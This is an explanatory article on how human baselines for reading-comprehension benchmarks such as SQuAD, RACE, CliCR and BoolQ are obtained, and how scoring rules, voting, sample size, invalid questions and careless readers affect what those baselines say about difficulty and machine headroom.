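# Human performance baselines on reading-comprehension benchmarks as measures of question difficulty and of machines' remaining headroom

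## What is a human baseline on a reading-comprehension benchmark, and what is it for?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts with questions about them and a fixed rule for marking the answers. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well computer programs answer such questions. Many researchers who publish a benchmark also report a human baseline, which is the score that a stated group of people gets on it under stated conditions.

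Researchers use the human baseline, a single score, to judge how hard the questions are, how much machines can still improve, and which benchmarks deserve more work. Whether the score supports all these judgements depends on who answered the questions, what materials they had, and how the researchers marked their answers.

### Passages, questions and answers

Every item in a reading-comprehension benchmark has three parts: a passage, a question and a gold answer, which the benchmark counts as correct. Dzendzik, Vogel and Foster (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, surveyed 60 English datasets released up to the end of 2020 and included only those with all three parts. Wikipedia supplied passages for 23 of the 60. Other passages came from news stories, novels, school exams or medical case reports. The median passage length was 329 tokens (roughly, words). Crowdworkers,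 whom researchers recruit online and pay by the task, helped create 37 of the datasets.

Researchers usually divide the questions into portions. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) put 80% of the articles in the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*) into a training set, from which a program learns, 10% into a development set, which its makers use to adjust it, and 10% into a test set. Researchers judge a program by its test-set score because those questions are new to the program.

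Answers come in several formats. In a multiple-choice question, the reader picks from a short list. One story in MCTest, a 2013 collection of children's stories, opens on Jessie Bear's birthday. The question is who was having a birthday, and the options are Jessie Bear, Lion, Tiger and no one. In a span question, the reader copies a stretch of words from the passage. One SQuAD passage mentions that Rivera had been a linebacker with the Chicago Bears in Super Bowl XX. The question is what team he played for in that game, and the gold answer is "Chicago Bears".

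Three other formats are common. A cloze (missing-word) question is a sentence with a gap to fill, with or without a list of candidate answers. A free-answer question can be answered in any words, including ones that aren't in the passage. A yes-or-no question occasionally allows "maybe" as a third answer.

### Scoring an answer

For multiple-choice and yes/no questions the usual measure is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. Span answers need something more forgiving, since two readers can mark slightly different stretches of text and both be right. Researchers therefore tend to report two figures. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a gold answer after minor clean-up of punctuation, case and articles. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019), a survey of methods, treats it as a variant of accuracy. F1 gives partial credit for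 word overlap, and it combines two quantities:

- Precision is the share of words in the given answer that also occur in the gold answer.
- Recall is the share of words in the gold answer that also occur in the given answer.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is high only when both are high.

Suppose the gold answer is "Chicago Bears" and someone answers "the Chicago Bears team". The scoring program drops the article, and the remaining three words differ from the gold answer, so EM is 0. Precision is 2/3 because two of the three words occur in the gold answer, and recall is 1 because both gold words occur in the given answer. F1 is then 2 × 2/3 × 1 ÷ (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. If a question has several gold answers, the program keeps the best match. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually on a scale from 0 to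 100.

Accuracy is the most common of these measures. *A Survey on Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) covers 57 tasks, of which 37% use F1 and 23% use exact match. All but one of the multiple-choice tasks use accuracy. For free-form answers, researchers often use BLEU and ROUGE-L, which measure shared word sequences and come from work on translation and summarisation.

Benchmarks that report F1 can also calculate it by different rules. *DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which requires readers to count, sort or add up facts from a paragraph, sets F1 to zero whenever the number in an answer is wrong, however many other words match. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage does not answer. On those questions, a reader gets full marks for declining to answer and zero otherwise.

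Both EM and F1 compare words, so a correct answer in different words loses marks, whether a person or a machine gives it. *CliCR* (Šuster and Daelemans, 2018), a benchmark of gaps to fill in summaries of medical case reports, gives the example of "renal failure" and "kidney breakdown", which mean much the same but share no word. *Quasar* (Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen, 2017) reports that human testers lost marks for typing "0" where the gold answer was "zero". A human score below 100 therefore reflects both misreadings and differences in wording, and the score alone does not separate them.

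### The gap, the headroom and the ceiling

SQuAD, released in 2016, set a pattern that many later benchmarks followed. Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar and colleagues built a fairly simple statistical model, a logistic regression that rates each candidate span on features such as the words it shares with the question. It scored 51.0 F1 and 40.4 exact match on the test set. Humans scored 86.8 F1 and 77.0 exact match. The researchers obtained the human scores by marking one crowdworker's answers against those of others. Most human mismatches came from inessential phrases, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which helps explain why the human exact-match score was so much lower than the human F1.

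The human–machine gap is the human baseline minus the best machine score on the same measure. The researchers' own model trailed the human baseline by 35.8 points of F1, which they took as "plenty of room for advancement". Within about four months, a neural network had reached 70.3 F1 and more than halved the gap, though the researchers expected the rest to be harder to close. By 2018 some systems had passed the human exact-match score, making the gap on that measure negative. Dzendzik and colleagues call a dataset "solved" once a machine scores above the reported human baseline.

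Machines that match the human baseline on a benchmark may still have headroom, which is the further improvement in score that would reflect better reading. Headroom ends at the ceiling, the highest score that better reading could earn given the benchmark's faulty or ambiguous questions. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) reports separate figures for the human baseline, machine performance and the ceiling. Its benchmark consists of 97,687 multiple-choice questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Crowdworkers answered 73.3% of a sample correctly, and the best program answered 44.1% of the test set correctly. The researchers also checked questions by hand and judged 94.5% of them valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer.

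The program scored 29.2 points below the crowdworkers and 50.4 points below the ceiling. A program that matched the crowdworkers could still have gained another 21 points by reading better. Lai and colleagues called the 94.5% "ceiling human performance", which can be confusing because nobody obtained that score by answering the questions. *DREAM* (2019), which introduced a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about dialogues, has a similar pair of figures: two annotators averaged 95.5% on a sample of the test questions, and 98.6% of the sampled questions were valid.

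### Earlier comparisons with human readers

Researchers were comparing programs with human readers before these datasets existed. In *Benchmarking Text Understanding Systems to Human Performance*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (1990) gave more than 300 pupils in southern California one text from each of six research programs, along with the 48 questions that the programs could answer about those texts. They marked every answer from 0 to 2 points. Together the six programs earned 81 of 96 points. The sixth-graders averaged 69.30, the eighth-graders 72.39 and the eleventh-graders 81.49.

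The programs of 1990 scored about as well as eleventh-graders from an honours English class, but they did not read as well as those students. The programmers had picked the texts and questions to show what their systems could do, and one of the six, JULIP, could handle only a single text and three questions about it. Butler and colleagues acknowledged this limit and called their work exploratory. Their study is an early case in which the human score was sound enough but was still little help in judging how machines read in general, because the choice of questions favoured the machines.

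Later researchers began with questions that nobody had written to suit a particular program. In 1999 Hirschman and colleagues assembled 600 real comprehension questions for the third to sixth grades, and in 2013 MCTest added 660 stories written by crowdworkers. Both collections were too small to train later statistical models, and SQuAD was designed to fix this shortage.

### What researchers use the score for

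Dzendzik and colleagues name two uses for a human score. One is to indicate how difficult a dataset is, and they contrast the low human scores on CliCR and Quasar with the very high ones on DREAM and DROP. The other is to compare machines with people. A large gap between people and the best program may direct researchers to datasets that few have studied, and CliCR is one of their examples.

The scores do vary a great deal, as this selection from the original papers shows.

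| Dataset | Who answered | Human baseline | Measure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliCR (medical case reports) | one medical expert / one novice | 53.7 / 45.1 | F1 | Šuster and Daelemans |
| Quasar-S (software terms) | expert without any text / non-experts with a search engine | 46.8 / 50.0 | accuracy | Dhingra and colleagues |
| Quasar-T (trivia) | expert without any text / non-experts with a search engine | 60.4 / 60.6 | F1 | Dhingra and colleagues |
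| RACE (school exams) | crowdworkers | 73.3 | accuracy | Lai and colleagues |
| SQuAD 2.0 (Wikipedia) | crowdworkers, by majority vote | 89.5 | F1 | Rajpurkar and colleagues |
| DREAM (dialogues) | two annotators | 95.5 | accuracy | *DREAM* |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | the dataset's authors | 96.4 | F1 | Dua and colleagues |

The scores in the table can't be compared directly, and their order is not a ranking of difficulty, because the benchmarks differ in their measures and in the score possible without reading. Random guessing gets about a third of the questions right on DREAM and a quarter on RACE. A program that answers none of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 scores 48.9 F1, about the same as the novice reader scored on CliCR. On DROP, a program that always gives the most frequent answers for the type of question scores 1.4 F1.

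Two entries in the survey's table also need care. For DREAM, the table lists the ceiling of 98.6 instead of the two annotators' score. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, uses the exam's pass mark of 60% in place of a human score. Programs had reached 75.3%, which was enough for the "solved" label.

Dataset creators often also use the human score to check their own work. Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers to answer the questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development and test sets to confirm that the data were clean. If people do well, the questions presumably make sense and the gold answers are mostly right, so a low machine score suggests a weakness in the machine. The typical case for a new dataset therefore combines a high human score with a low machine score. The best program Rajpurkar and colleagues tested trailed people by 23.2 F1 points on SQuAD 2.0, while a program of the same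 design had trailed by only 5.4 on the previous version. Dua and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, when their own model scored 47.0 F1 on DROP and people scored 96.4.

In this argument, a high human score counts in the dataset's favor, and its creators are interested in how difficult it is for machines. In the survey's first use, a low human score indicates that the questions are difficult for people. The same number serves both purposes, so readers have to know which one is meant.

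Dzendzik and colleagues caution that a human score is usually an average over people who differ in age, concentration, interest in the subject and prior knowledge of it. In the 1990 study, sixth-graders averaged 69.30 points, but individual pupils scored anywhere from 36 to 85, and at least some pupils in every grade beat the combined total of the six programs. In CliCR, the reader with medical training scored 8.6 F1 points higher than the reader without it on the same questions. Because there was only one reader of each kind, the gap could be due to the training or to other differences between the two people.

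Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, ran a human evaluation of nine existing AI benchmarks and argued that current practice poorly represents the variation and uncertainty in people's responses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes basing human baselines on a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. None of the groups in the table fits that description. They range from a single novice to the people who wrote the test, and all of their scores are usually called "human performance".

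## How is the human score obtained, and how precise is it?

Researchers can combine people's answers into one score in several ways, and the choice of method can change the score by several points even when everyone reads equally well. The score's precision depends on how many questions people answered and how many people took part.

### Marking one reader against the others

The crowdworker who wrote each SQuAD question also gave one answer to it. For the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least two more answers to each question. Each additional crowdworker saw all of an article's paragraphs and questions and selected the shortest stretch of text that answered each question, at a recommended speed of five questions in two minutes. The researchers treated the second answer to each question as the human answer and the others as gold answers.

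This method takes little extra annotation, because a benchmark of this kind needs several gold answers anyway. But it counts any disagreement between readers as a human mistake, even when they disagree only about where the answer starts and ends. Suppose the second reader chose "monsoon trough" and the others chose "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring program drops "the", leaving two words in the second reader's answer and four in the others'. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67 and exact match is 0, although all the readers found the right place and understood it.

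Human scores by answer type fit this explanation. On the development set, people scored 95.4 F1 on names of people and 93.9 on dates, where the boundaries are usually obvious, but only 84.5 on clauses and 82.4 on verb phrases. Some of that difference may reflect real difficulty, since questions answered by a clause can also be harder to understand.

The scoring also favors the machine because only the best match counts, and when three answers are collected, the machine's answer is compared with all three but a person's with only the other two. If every question had two equally good answers and every reader picked one at random, a person would match at least one of the two other readers 75% of the time (1 − 1/4), while a machine that reads exactly as well would match at least one of the three readers 87.5% of the time (1 − 1/8). Few real questions are this ambiguous, so the actual advantage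 is presumably much smaller.

*QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) removes this advantage. Its 98,407 questions come from conversations in which one crowdworker asks about a section of a Wikipedia article that only the other can see. The questions are often open-ended and many have several valid answers, so the score depends heavily on the number of gold answers. Each test question has five. The researchers leave out each gold answer in turn, score the machine against the remaining four, and average the five results. They also score people against four answers, which gave a human baseline of 81.1 F1.

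### Why SQuAD 1.1 has more than one human score

The 2016 paper reports human scores of 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1 on the test set, and 80.3 and 90.5 on the development set, all for version 1.0 of the data. For version 1.1, which later researchers used, lecture slides from the University of Illinois give a human test score of 82.304 exact match and 91.221 F1. Rajpurkar and colleagues printed the same figures, rounded, in their 2018 paper on SQuAD 2.0, without explaining why the score had risen. The survey by Dzendzik and colleagues still lists 86.8. "Human F1 on SQuAD" can therefore refer to 86.8, 90.5 or 91.2, each of which is correct for its own version and portion of the data.

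The difference between the two human scores is large enough to change whether a system outscores people. One system in the 2018 paper scored 78.6 exact match on SQuAD, 3.7 points below the human score of 82.3. It would have been 1.6 points above the older human score of 77.0, and SQuAD would have counted as solved on that measure.

### Taking a vote

For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues stopped using a single person's answer as the human answer, because they thought this method had probably underestimated human performance. They hired new crowdworkers and showed them a whole article at a time, with answerable and unanswerable questions shuffled together. The workers knew to expect both kinds and had about a minute per question. On average, 4.8 people answered each question, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human answer. They broke ties by preferring an answer to "unanswerable"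 and a shorter answer to a longer one.

On SQuAD 2.0, the vote scored 86.9 exact match and 89.5 F1. Its F1 is lower than the single reader's on version 1.1, but this does not show that voting lowers scores, because about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions are unanswerable and version 1.1 had no unanswerable questions.

Other researchers have combined readers' answers by vote on a smaller scale. In the MultiRC benchmark, each question has a list of possible answers, any number of which may be true, and readers have to combine several sentences to judge them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), a review of how human scores were obtained for language-understanding tasks, reports that four native speakers answered all 166 MultiRC test questions and their answers were combined by majority vote. The combined answers scored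 81.8 F1 over the individual options but were right on every option for only 51.9% of questions. The second figure is less surprising given that a question has about eleven options and one mistake makes the whole question count as wrong.

MultiRC has a second human score. *Looking Beyond the Surface* (Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reported 88.1 F1 on a subset of the data. Most comparisons use the 81.8 figure because it appears in SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks with a shared leaderboard.

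Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, took the human scores for four of their tasks, MultiRC among them, from earlier papers. For the others they ran their own two-stage procedure:

1. In the training stage, crowdworkers read instructions and answered up to 30 development questions, checking each answer against the gold answer. Those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median of all workers could continue.
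2. In the main stage, five of these workers answered each of 100 randomly chosen test questions, and the majority decided. On one small task they answered the whole test set.

One of the tasks measured this way was BoolQ, which pairs yes/no questions that people had typed into Google with a paragraph from Wikipedia. The combined vote of five people was right on 89.0% of the sample. All five had been trained and came from the better half of those who tried.

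### Experts, novices and a pass mark

Voting makes less sense when researchers want to know how much specialist knowledge helps. For CliCR, Šuster and Daelemans had an expert and a novice answer the same 100 questions separately. The expert scored 53.7 F1 and the novice 45.1. Each question took about 15 minutes, including reading the case report, which helps explain why there were only two readers and 100 questions.

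The expert's lead varies with the measure. The expert scored 35 to the novice's 31 on exact match, but the novice was very slightly ahead on a measure of shared four-word sequences. The expert's lead was largest on questions that call for background medical knowledge, where the expert's average F1 was about 10 points higher, so training is a plausible reason for the lead. Both readers also lost marks regardless of skill because about 16% of the questions had no answer in the report. They answered questions from the validation portion of the data, whereas the machines answered the test portion.

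MedQA's figure of 60% is a pass mark, the lowest result that examiners will accept, and not a measurement of readers' performance. Candidates who pass may average far more. A machine that scores above 60% has passed the exam, but it may still have done worse than a typical successful candidate.

### How much a vote can raise the score

Voting helps because different people slip on different questions. Suppose that each of five readers is right 80% of the time on two-way questions, and that their errors are independent, so that one reader's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

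| Readers who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| all five | 0.8⁵ = 0.328 |
| exactly four | 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.410 |
| exactly three | 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.205 |
| at least three | 0.942 |

The group scores about 94%, 14 points more than any of its members, and nobody has read the text any better.

SuperGLUE mixes averaged and voted human scores. In its WiC task, people judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. According to Declerck and colleagues, four people answered 100 questions each and scored between 79% and 82%, and the human baseline of 80% is the average of their scores. The BoolQ baseline of 89.0% comes from a vote. A typical BoolQ worker could have been right only about 74% of the time if the workers' errors were independent, or 89% of the time if they all made the same errors. The voted score alone doesn't show where in this range the individuals were.

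In practice errors are not independent, so the gain is smaller than 14 points. The most common reason is probably that some questions are harder for everyone. If individuals are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, their average is still 80%. A vote of five raises the score to 99% on the easier questions but lowers it to 32% on the hard ones, because the majority there is usually wrong. The overall score is 86%, a gain of 6 points.

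Misleading passages have the same effect. The people who wrote the unanswerable questions for SQuAD 2.0 made sure that each paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. When human readers wrongly answered such a question, about half of their answers were exactly that phrase. If all five readers of a question choose the same wrong phrase, a majority vote can't correct the error.

Faulty gold answers also produce shared errors. Declerck and colleagues found one in BoolQ, where the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. According to the passage, shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the gold answer is yes. Nearly all careful readers will answer no, so adding more voters makes the majority answer more certain to be marked wrong.

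Whether a machine should be compared with individuals or with a vote depends on the claim being tested. Researchers should use individual scores to test whether a program reads as well as a person, since someone working alone has no colleagues to correct mistakes. The vote is a better measure of how well careful people can answer the questions. A single model may score below a five-person vote and still beat most of the people who voted.

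Developers also combine models. In June 2021, the top system on Stanford University's SQuAD 2.0 leaderboard was an ensemble, in which several models produce each answer together. It scored 93.2 F1, compared with 89.5 for humans. In that case, it was reasonable to compare a group of people with a group of models.

### How much depends on the choice of questions

When people answer only a sample of the test set, their score depends partly on which questions happened to be in it. If they are right on a share p of n randomly chosen questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

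1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The BoolQ human baseline is 89% accuracy on 100 questions, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11/100) = 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. The same procedure on the full test set could plausibly have given anything from about 83% to 95%.

Of the five leading models on the SuperGLUE leaderboard that Declerck and colleagues list, the best on BoolQ scored 92.4%. It answered all 3,245 test questions, so its margin of error was only about 0.9 points. It led the human baseline by 3.4 points, but the margin of error on that difference was about 6.2 points, so the model may have been nearly 10 points better than the five-person vote or almost 3 points worse. The leaderboard ranked the model above people, but the human sample of 100 questions was too small to support that ranking. With about 350 questions, a 3.4-point lead would have been just large enough to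 distinguish from chance.

The table applies the formula to the other baselines, using accuracy or exact match because the formula works only when each answer is scored as right or wrong. For F1, one would need to know how much the scores vary from question to question.

| Benchmark | Whose answers | Questions | Human baseline | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | one crowdworker per question | 9,533 | 82.3 | ±0.8 |
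| SQuAD 2.0 | vote of 4.8 crowdworkers on average | 8,862 | 86.9 | ±0.7 |
| BoolQ | vote of five trained crowdworkers | 100 | 89.0 | ±6.1 |
| MultiRC | vote of four native speakers | 166 or fewer | 51.9 | ±7.6 or more |
| CliCR | one expert | 100 | 35 | ±9.3 |
| CliCR | one novice | 100 | 31 | ±9.1 |

Wang and colleagues note that the human score for MultiRC comes from an earlier release, which held only part of their test set, so the number of questions behind the score is uncertain. For both versions of SQuAD, people answered the entire test set, so the margin of error matters only for generalising to other questions of the same kind.

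The best machine on CliCR in 2018 scored 24.5 exact match, just outside the expert's margin of error and well inside the novice's. The exact-match scores are therefore fair evidence that the machine trailed the expert, but little evidence that it trailed the novice.

### How much depends on the choice of people

The margins in the table account only for the choice of questions, not for the choice of person answering them, who might have read better or worse than someone else. For CliCR this second uncertainty cannot be estimated, because only one expert answered the questions. More questions would have measured that expert's performance more precisely, but would not have shown how much experts differ.

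Suppose readers' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. A baseline from one reader then estimates the average for readers in general to within about ±10 points, however many questions that reader answers. The margin falls to about ±5 points with four readers and ±2 with 25. Researchers seldom know the standard deviation in advance, and if they have to estimate it from only four readers, the margin grows from ±5 to about ±8 points.

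Large crowdsourced baselines are less precise than their question counts suggest. In SQuAD, one additional crowdworker handled a whole article, and the version 1.1 test set has 9,533 questions but only 46 articles, so a careless worker could spoil about 200 answers. The 2016 results suggest that something like this happened. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided the articles at random and used the same procedure throughout, yet the human exact-match score was 80.3 on the development set and 77.0 on the test set. With roughly 10,000 questions in each set, chance differences between individual questions would explain a gap of only about 1 point. The rest probably comes from differences between articles or between workers, so the true margin for SQuAD must be wider than the ±0.8 in the table.

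### Comparing question by question

An average can also hide where a machine falls short. If people average 60 F1 on one question and 90 on another, a machine that scores 100 on the first and 50 on the second has the same average, 75, despite doing much worse on the second. This happens easily when a question has several valid answers, because people then score low against each other, while a machine that reproduces one of the gold answers exactly gets full marks.

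Choi and colleagues introduced the human equivalence score (HEQ) for this reason. HEQ-Q is the percentage of questions on which the machine's F1 equals or exceeds the human F1, which would be 50% in the example. HEQ-D is the percentage of dialogues in which the machine reaches the human F1 on every question. Under both measures, scoring above the human F1 on one question cannot offset scoring below it on another.

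The best model in the 2018 paper scored 60.1 F1 on the test set, 21 points behind people. Its HEQ-Q was 54.8 (the paper's text rounds this up to 60%) and its HEQ-D was 4.0. According to *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (2020), the best single model on the leaderboard in late November 2019 scored 73.5 F1, 69.8 HEQ-Q and 12.1 HEQ-D. The F1 gap had shrunk to under 8 points, but the model still did worse than people on about three questions in ten and kept up with them throughout only about one dialogue in eight.

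Choi and colleagues excluded questions with a human F1 below 40 from these figures because many of them were of poor quality. Without this filter, the human baseline falls from 81.1 to 74.7 F1, while the best 2018 model's score falls only from 60.1 to 57.8. The filter widened the human–machine gap from about 17 points to 21. Removing bad questions is reasonable, but selecting questions by how well people did on them is bound to favor people.

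People score 100 on both versions of HEQ by definition, because the standard is their own average on each question. An individual would score lower, because anyone falls below the average on some questions. A machine with an HEQ-Q of 90 might therefore already match that average more consistently than most of the people who set it. To find out, researchers would have to score each annotator the same way.

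## Does a low human score mean that the questions are hard?

A low human score does not by itself show that the questions are hard to answer by reading. People also lose marks when they lack background knowledge, a question has no single correct answer, the scoring rule rejects good answers, or they don't try hard. For example, crowdworkers got about a quarter of the exam questions in RACE wrong, and later experiments suggest that faulty questions and hurried readers account for most of those errors.

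### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause of a low score | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The questions demand careful reading or inference | Attentive readers miss a question but accept the gold answer once someone shows them the evidence in the passage |
| Readers lack subject knowledge | Experts beat otherwise similar novices, mainly on questions that need the knowledge |
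| Questions are invalid | Attentive readers who have not seen the gold answer report several correct answers, or none |
| The measure is strict | The score rises when someone marks the same answers again by meaning |
| Readers answer carelessly | The score rises on the same questions when researchers supervise, screen or better reward the readers |

Several causes can act at once, and some observations fit more than one of them. If university students in a laboratory beat online workers, they may have paid more attention or they may read better. Researchers also tend to estimate real difficulty from what is left after allowing for the other four causes, so any mistake about those causes affects the estimate.

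When none of these causes applies, people should get nearly everything right. *OKBench* (2025), which introduced a method for generating benchmarks automatically from recent articles, comes close to this. Its annotators guessed only 10% of the answers correctly before reading the article, and they all chose the gold answer every time after reading it. The questions therefore tested information that readers did not already know and could find in the text, but they were hardly difficult.

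### Subject knowledge in CliCR

Human scores on CliCR, the gap-filling benchmark based on medical case reports, are among the lowest on any reading benchmark. In the test by Šuster and Daelemans, the novice scored 45.1 F1 and the medically trained reader scored 53.7. Even if medical training explained the whole 8.6-point difference, that would be only about a sixth of the 54.9 points the novice lost. A specialist might have scored higher, since the reports focus on rare diseases and unusual cases from many branches of medicine.

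Invalid questions explain another part of the shortfall. Šuster and Daelemans created the gaps automatically by deleting a medical term from the "learning points" that accompany each report, and doctors sometimes put information there that appears nowhere else in the report. If the expert scored zero on the 16% of gaps that had no answer in the report, the expert's average on the rest was about 64 F1 (53.7 ÷ 0.84), still 36 points short of a perfect score.

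The measure probably accounts for some of those 36 points. To fill one gap, a reader must name what doctors should avoid by reducing a patient's steroids gradually, and the gold answer is "relapse". A doctor could reasonably write "adrenal insufficiency", a well-known danger of stopping steroids too fast, and would score zero. Šuster and Daelemans added about four synonyms per gold answer from a medical database, which helps a reader who writes "bedwetting" for "enuresis" but not one who writes a different answer that is also true. Nobody re-marked the two readers' answers by meaning, so it is unclear how many of the 36 points are due to difficult reading.

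### The scoring rule in NewsQA

Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016) attribute the low human score on *NewsQA* to the measure. They collected 119,633 questions about CNN news articles. One group of crowdworkers wrote the questions after seeing only the headline and summary points, and another marked the answers in the full article. Four English speakers then answered 1,000 of the questions and scored 69.4 F1 and 46.5 exact match. The researchers blamed the same boundary problem as in SQuAD: one reader may select "1996" and another "in 1996", and both are right.

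Trischler and colleagues also had the same four people answer 1,000 questions from the SQuAD development set, and they scored 80.7 F1 and 65.0 exact match. SQuAD's creators had reported 90.5 and 80.3 for that set. The questions came from the same pool, so their difficulty can't explain a gap of about 10 points in F1 and 15 in exact match. The gap must come mostly from who answered and how the researchers compared the answers.

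The four readers still scored 11.3 F1 points lower on NewsQA than on SQuAD. In relative terms, their NewsQA score was 28% lower on exact match, 14% lower on F1, and about 10% lower on BLEU and CIDEr, which measure shared word sequences. Exact match is the strictest measure and shows the largest drop, as one would expect if readers often found the right information but marked different boundaries. Contested gold answers seem to matter less, since the readers' F1 differed by only 1.4 points between questions whose gold answers crowdworkers had agreed on at once and those that needed another round of checking.

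NewsQA is probably also more demanding than SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues classified 1,000 questions from each dataset and found that 33.9% of NewsQA questions required inference or combining several sentences, compared with 20.5% in SQuAD. Marking the 1,000 human answers by meaning would show how much of the 11.3-point gap remains.

When answers are free text or spans, it can be hard to tell a strict measure from an invalid question. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 250 questions from each of three reading benchmarks, SQuAD 2.0, DROP and HotpotQA. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They rejected between 41 and 86 questions per benchmark, or 16% to 34%, mostly because the questions were so open that nobody could list all the acceptable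 answers. Others made no sense, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowdworker had made by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question. The true number may be higher, because the method misses any bad question for which every model gives the gold answer.

### Two explanations for the low score on RACE

RACE avoids some of these problems. Its questions are multiple-choice, so test-takers can't lose marks for how they word an answer. The questions come from English exams for Chinese pupils, so specialist knowledge should matter little. The plausible causes of a low score are hard questions, invalid questions and careless answering.

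Lai and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.70 for a middle-school passage with five questions and $1.00 for a high-school one. Two workers answered each of 500 questions and classified the reasoning it required. They got 85.1% right on the middle-school questions and 69.4% on the high-school ones, which gives 73.3% overall because high-school questions are weighted more heavily. Only workers with Amazon's "master" status could take part, but the researchers doubted that all of them had read the long high-school passages carefully.

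Because of that doubt, Lai and colleagues estimated the ceiling of 94.5%, the share of questions they judged valid. If they were right, faulty questions account for at most 5.5 of the 26.7 points the crowdworkers lost, and most of the rest was due to carelessness or real difficulty. They did not test this by giving the questions to more careful readers.

### The OneStopQA experiments

Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) ran such a test in *STARC*, with a second dataset for comparison. They wrote OneStopQA, a set of 486 multiple-choice questions about paragraphs from 30 Guardian articles, each in its original version and two simplified ones. Every question has four answers: the correct one, one based on a misreading of the crucial part of the paragraph, one that draws on a different part, and one with no support in the text. Before the main experiments, they piloted the questions online and rewrote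 those that were faulty or too easy to guess.

The main experiments used 1,296 question–passage pairs, half from each dataset. The OneStopQA half had three questions on each of 108 paragraphs, which appeared in their original and simplest versions. The RACE half had three questions on each of 108 middle-school and 108 high-school passages. The researchers ran three experiments on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. People answered with the passage in view in one experiment and guessed without it in another. In the third, they judged whether a question had one correct answer, more than one, or none.

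Each person took part in one experiment and saw two practice questions, then four real ones. The researchers excluded anyone who got a practice question wrong, and they collected responses from three valid participants for each pair in each experiment. In the answering and guessing experiments, people earned a bonus for every correct answer.

To check for carelessness, Berzak and colleagues then brought 12 students into the laboratory, six undergraduates and six postgraduates. Each answered 36 questions, half from each dataset, for a total of 432. These are the results, in per cent:

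| | RACE, middle school | RACE, high school | RACE, all | OneStopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy online | 85.8 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 80.7 |
| Accuracy in the laboratory | 90.7 | 82.2 | 84.7 | 95.3 |
| Questions that all three judges called invalid | 8.0 | 22.5 | 18.3 | 3.4 |
| Estimated ceiling | 94.7 | 86.4 | 88.8 | 97.9 |

The online accuracy on RACE is close to the 73.3% that Lai and colleagues found three years earlier with different workers, but the share of invalid questions is much higher, at 18.3% against their 5.5%. This may be because the online judges picked the correct answer themselves. Someone who checks a question with the gold answer at hand is likely to find that answer defensible and may overlook another option that is just as good.

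### How the ceiling formula works

Berzak and colleagues estimated how well a perfect reader could do on each dataset. A valid question counts as 1, because that reader will always get it right. An invalid question counts as 1 divided by the average number of answers the three judges considered correct. If a judge found no correct answer, the formula counts all four as correct, since the reader can only guess.

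Suppose a test has ten questions and the judges accept eight of them as valid. On the ninth, each judge marks two answers as correct, so the question counts as 1/2. On the tenth, one judge marks two answers, another marks three and the last marks none, which counts as four. The average is three, so the question counts as 1/3. The ceiling is (8 + 1/2 + 1/3) ÷ 10, or 88.3%.

The formula gave a ceiling of 88.8% for RACE and 97.9% for OneStopQA. In RACE, 18.3% of the questions are invalid and they lower the ceiling by 11.2 points, so the formula implies that a perfect reader would get about 39% of them right.

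Some features of the formula make the ceiling too high. It counts a question as fully valid when only two of the three judges reject it, and also when everyone agrees on a single answer that differs from the gold answer. Other features make the ceiling too low. The formula assumes that readers choose at random among the defensible answers, but they can often tell which one the examiner had in mind. Judges who skim a long passage may also miss the evidence and conclude that no answer is correct.

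### Why Berzak and colleagues blame faulty questions

On RACE, online readers scored 25.2 points below a perfect score and laboratory readers 15.3 points below. Based on the ceiling, invalid questions account for 11.2 of those 15.3 points, which leaves about 4 points for everything else, including real difficulty. On OneStopQA, laboratory readers scored 2.6 points below the ceiling. Laboratory accuracy differs by 10.6 points between the two datasets, but most of that difference disappears after accounting for invalid questions.

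The two halves of RACE show the same pattern. In the laboratory, people scored 8.5 points lower on the high-school questions than on the middle-school ones, but the ceiling is also 8.3 points lower, so readers finished about 4 points below it in both halves. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the high-school questions are harder.

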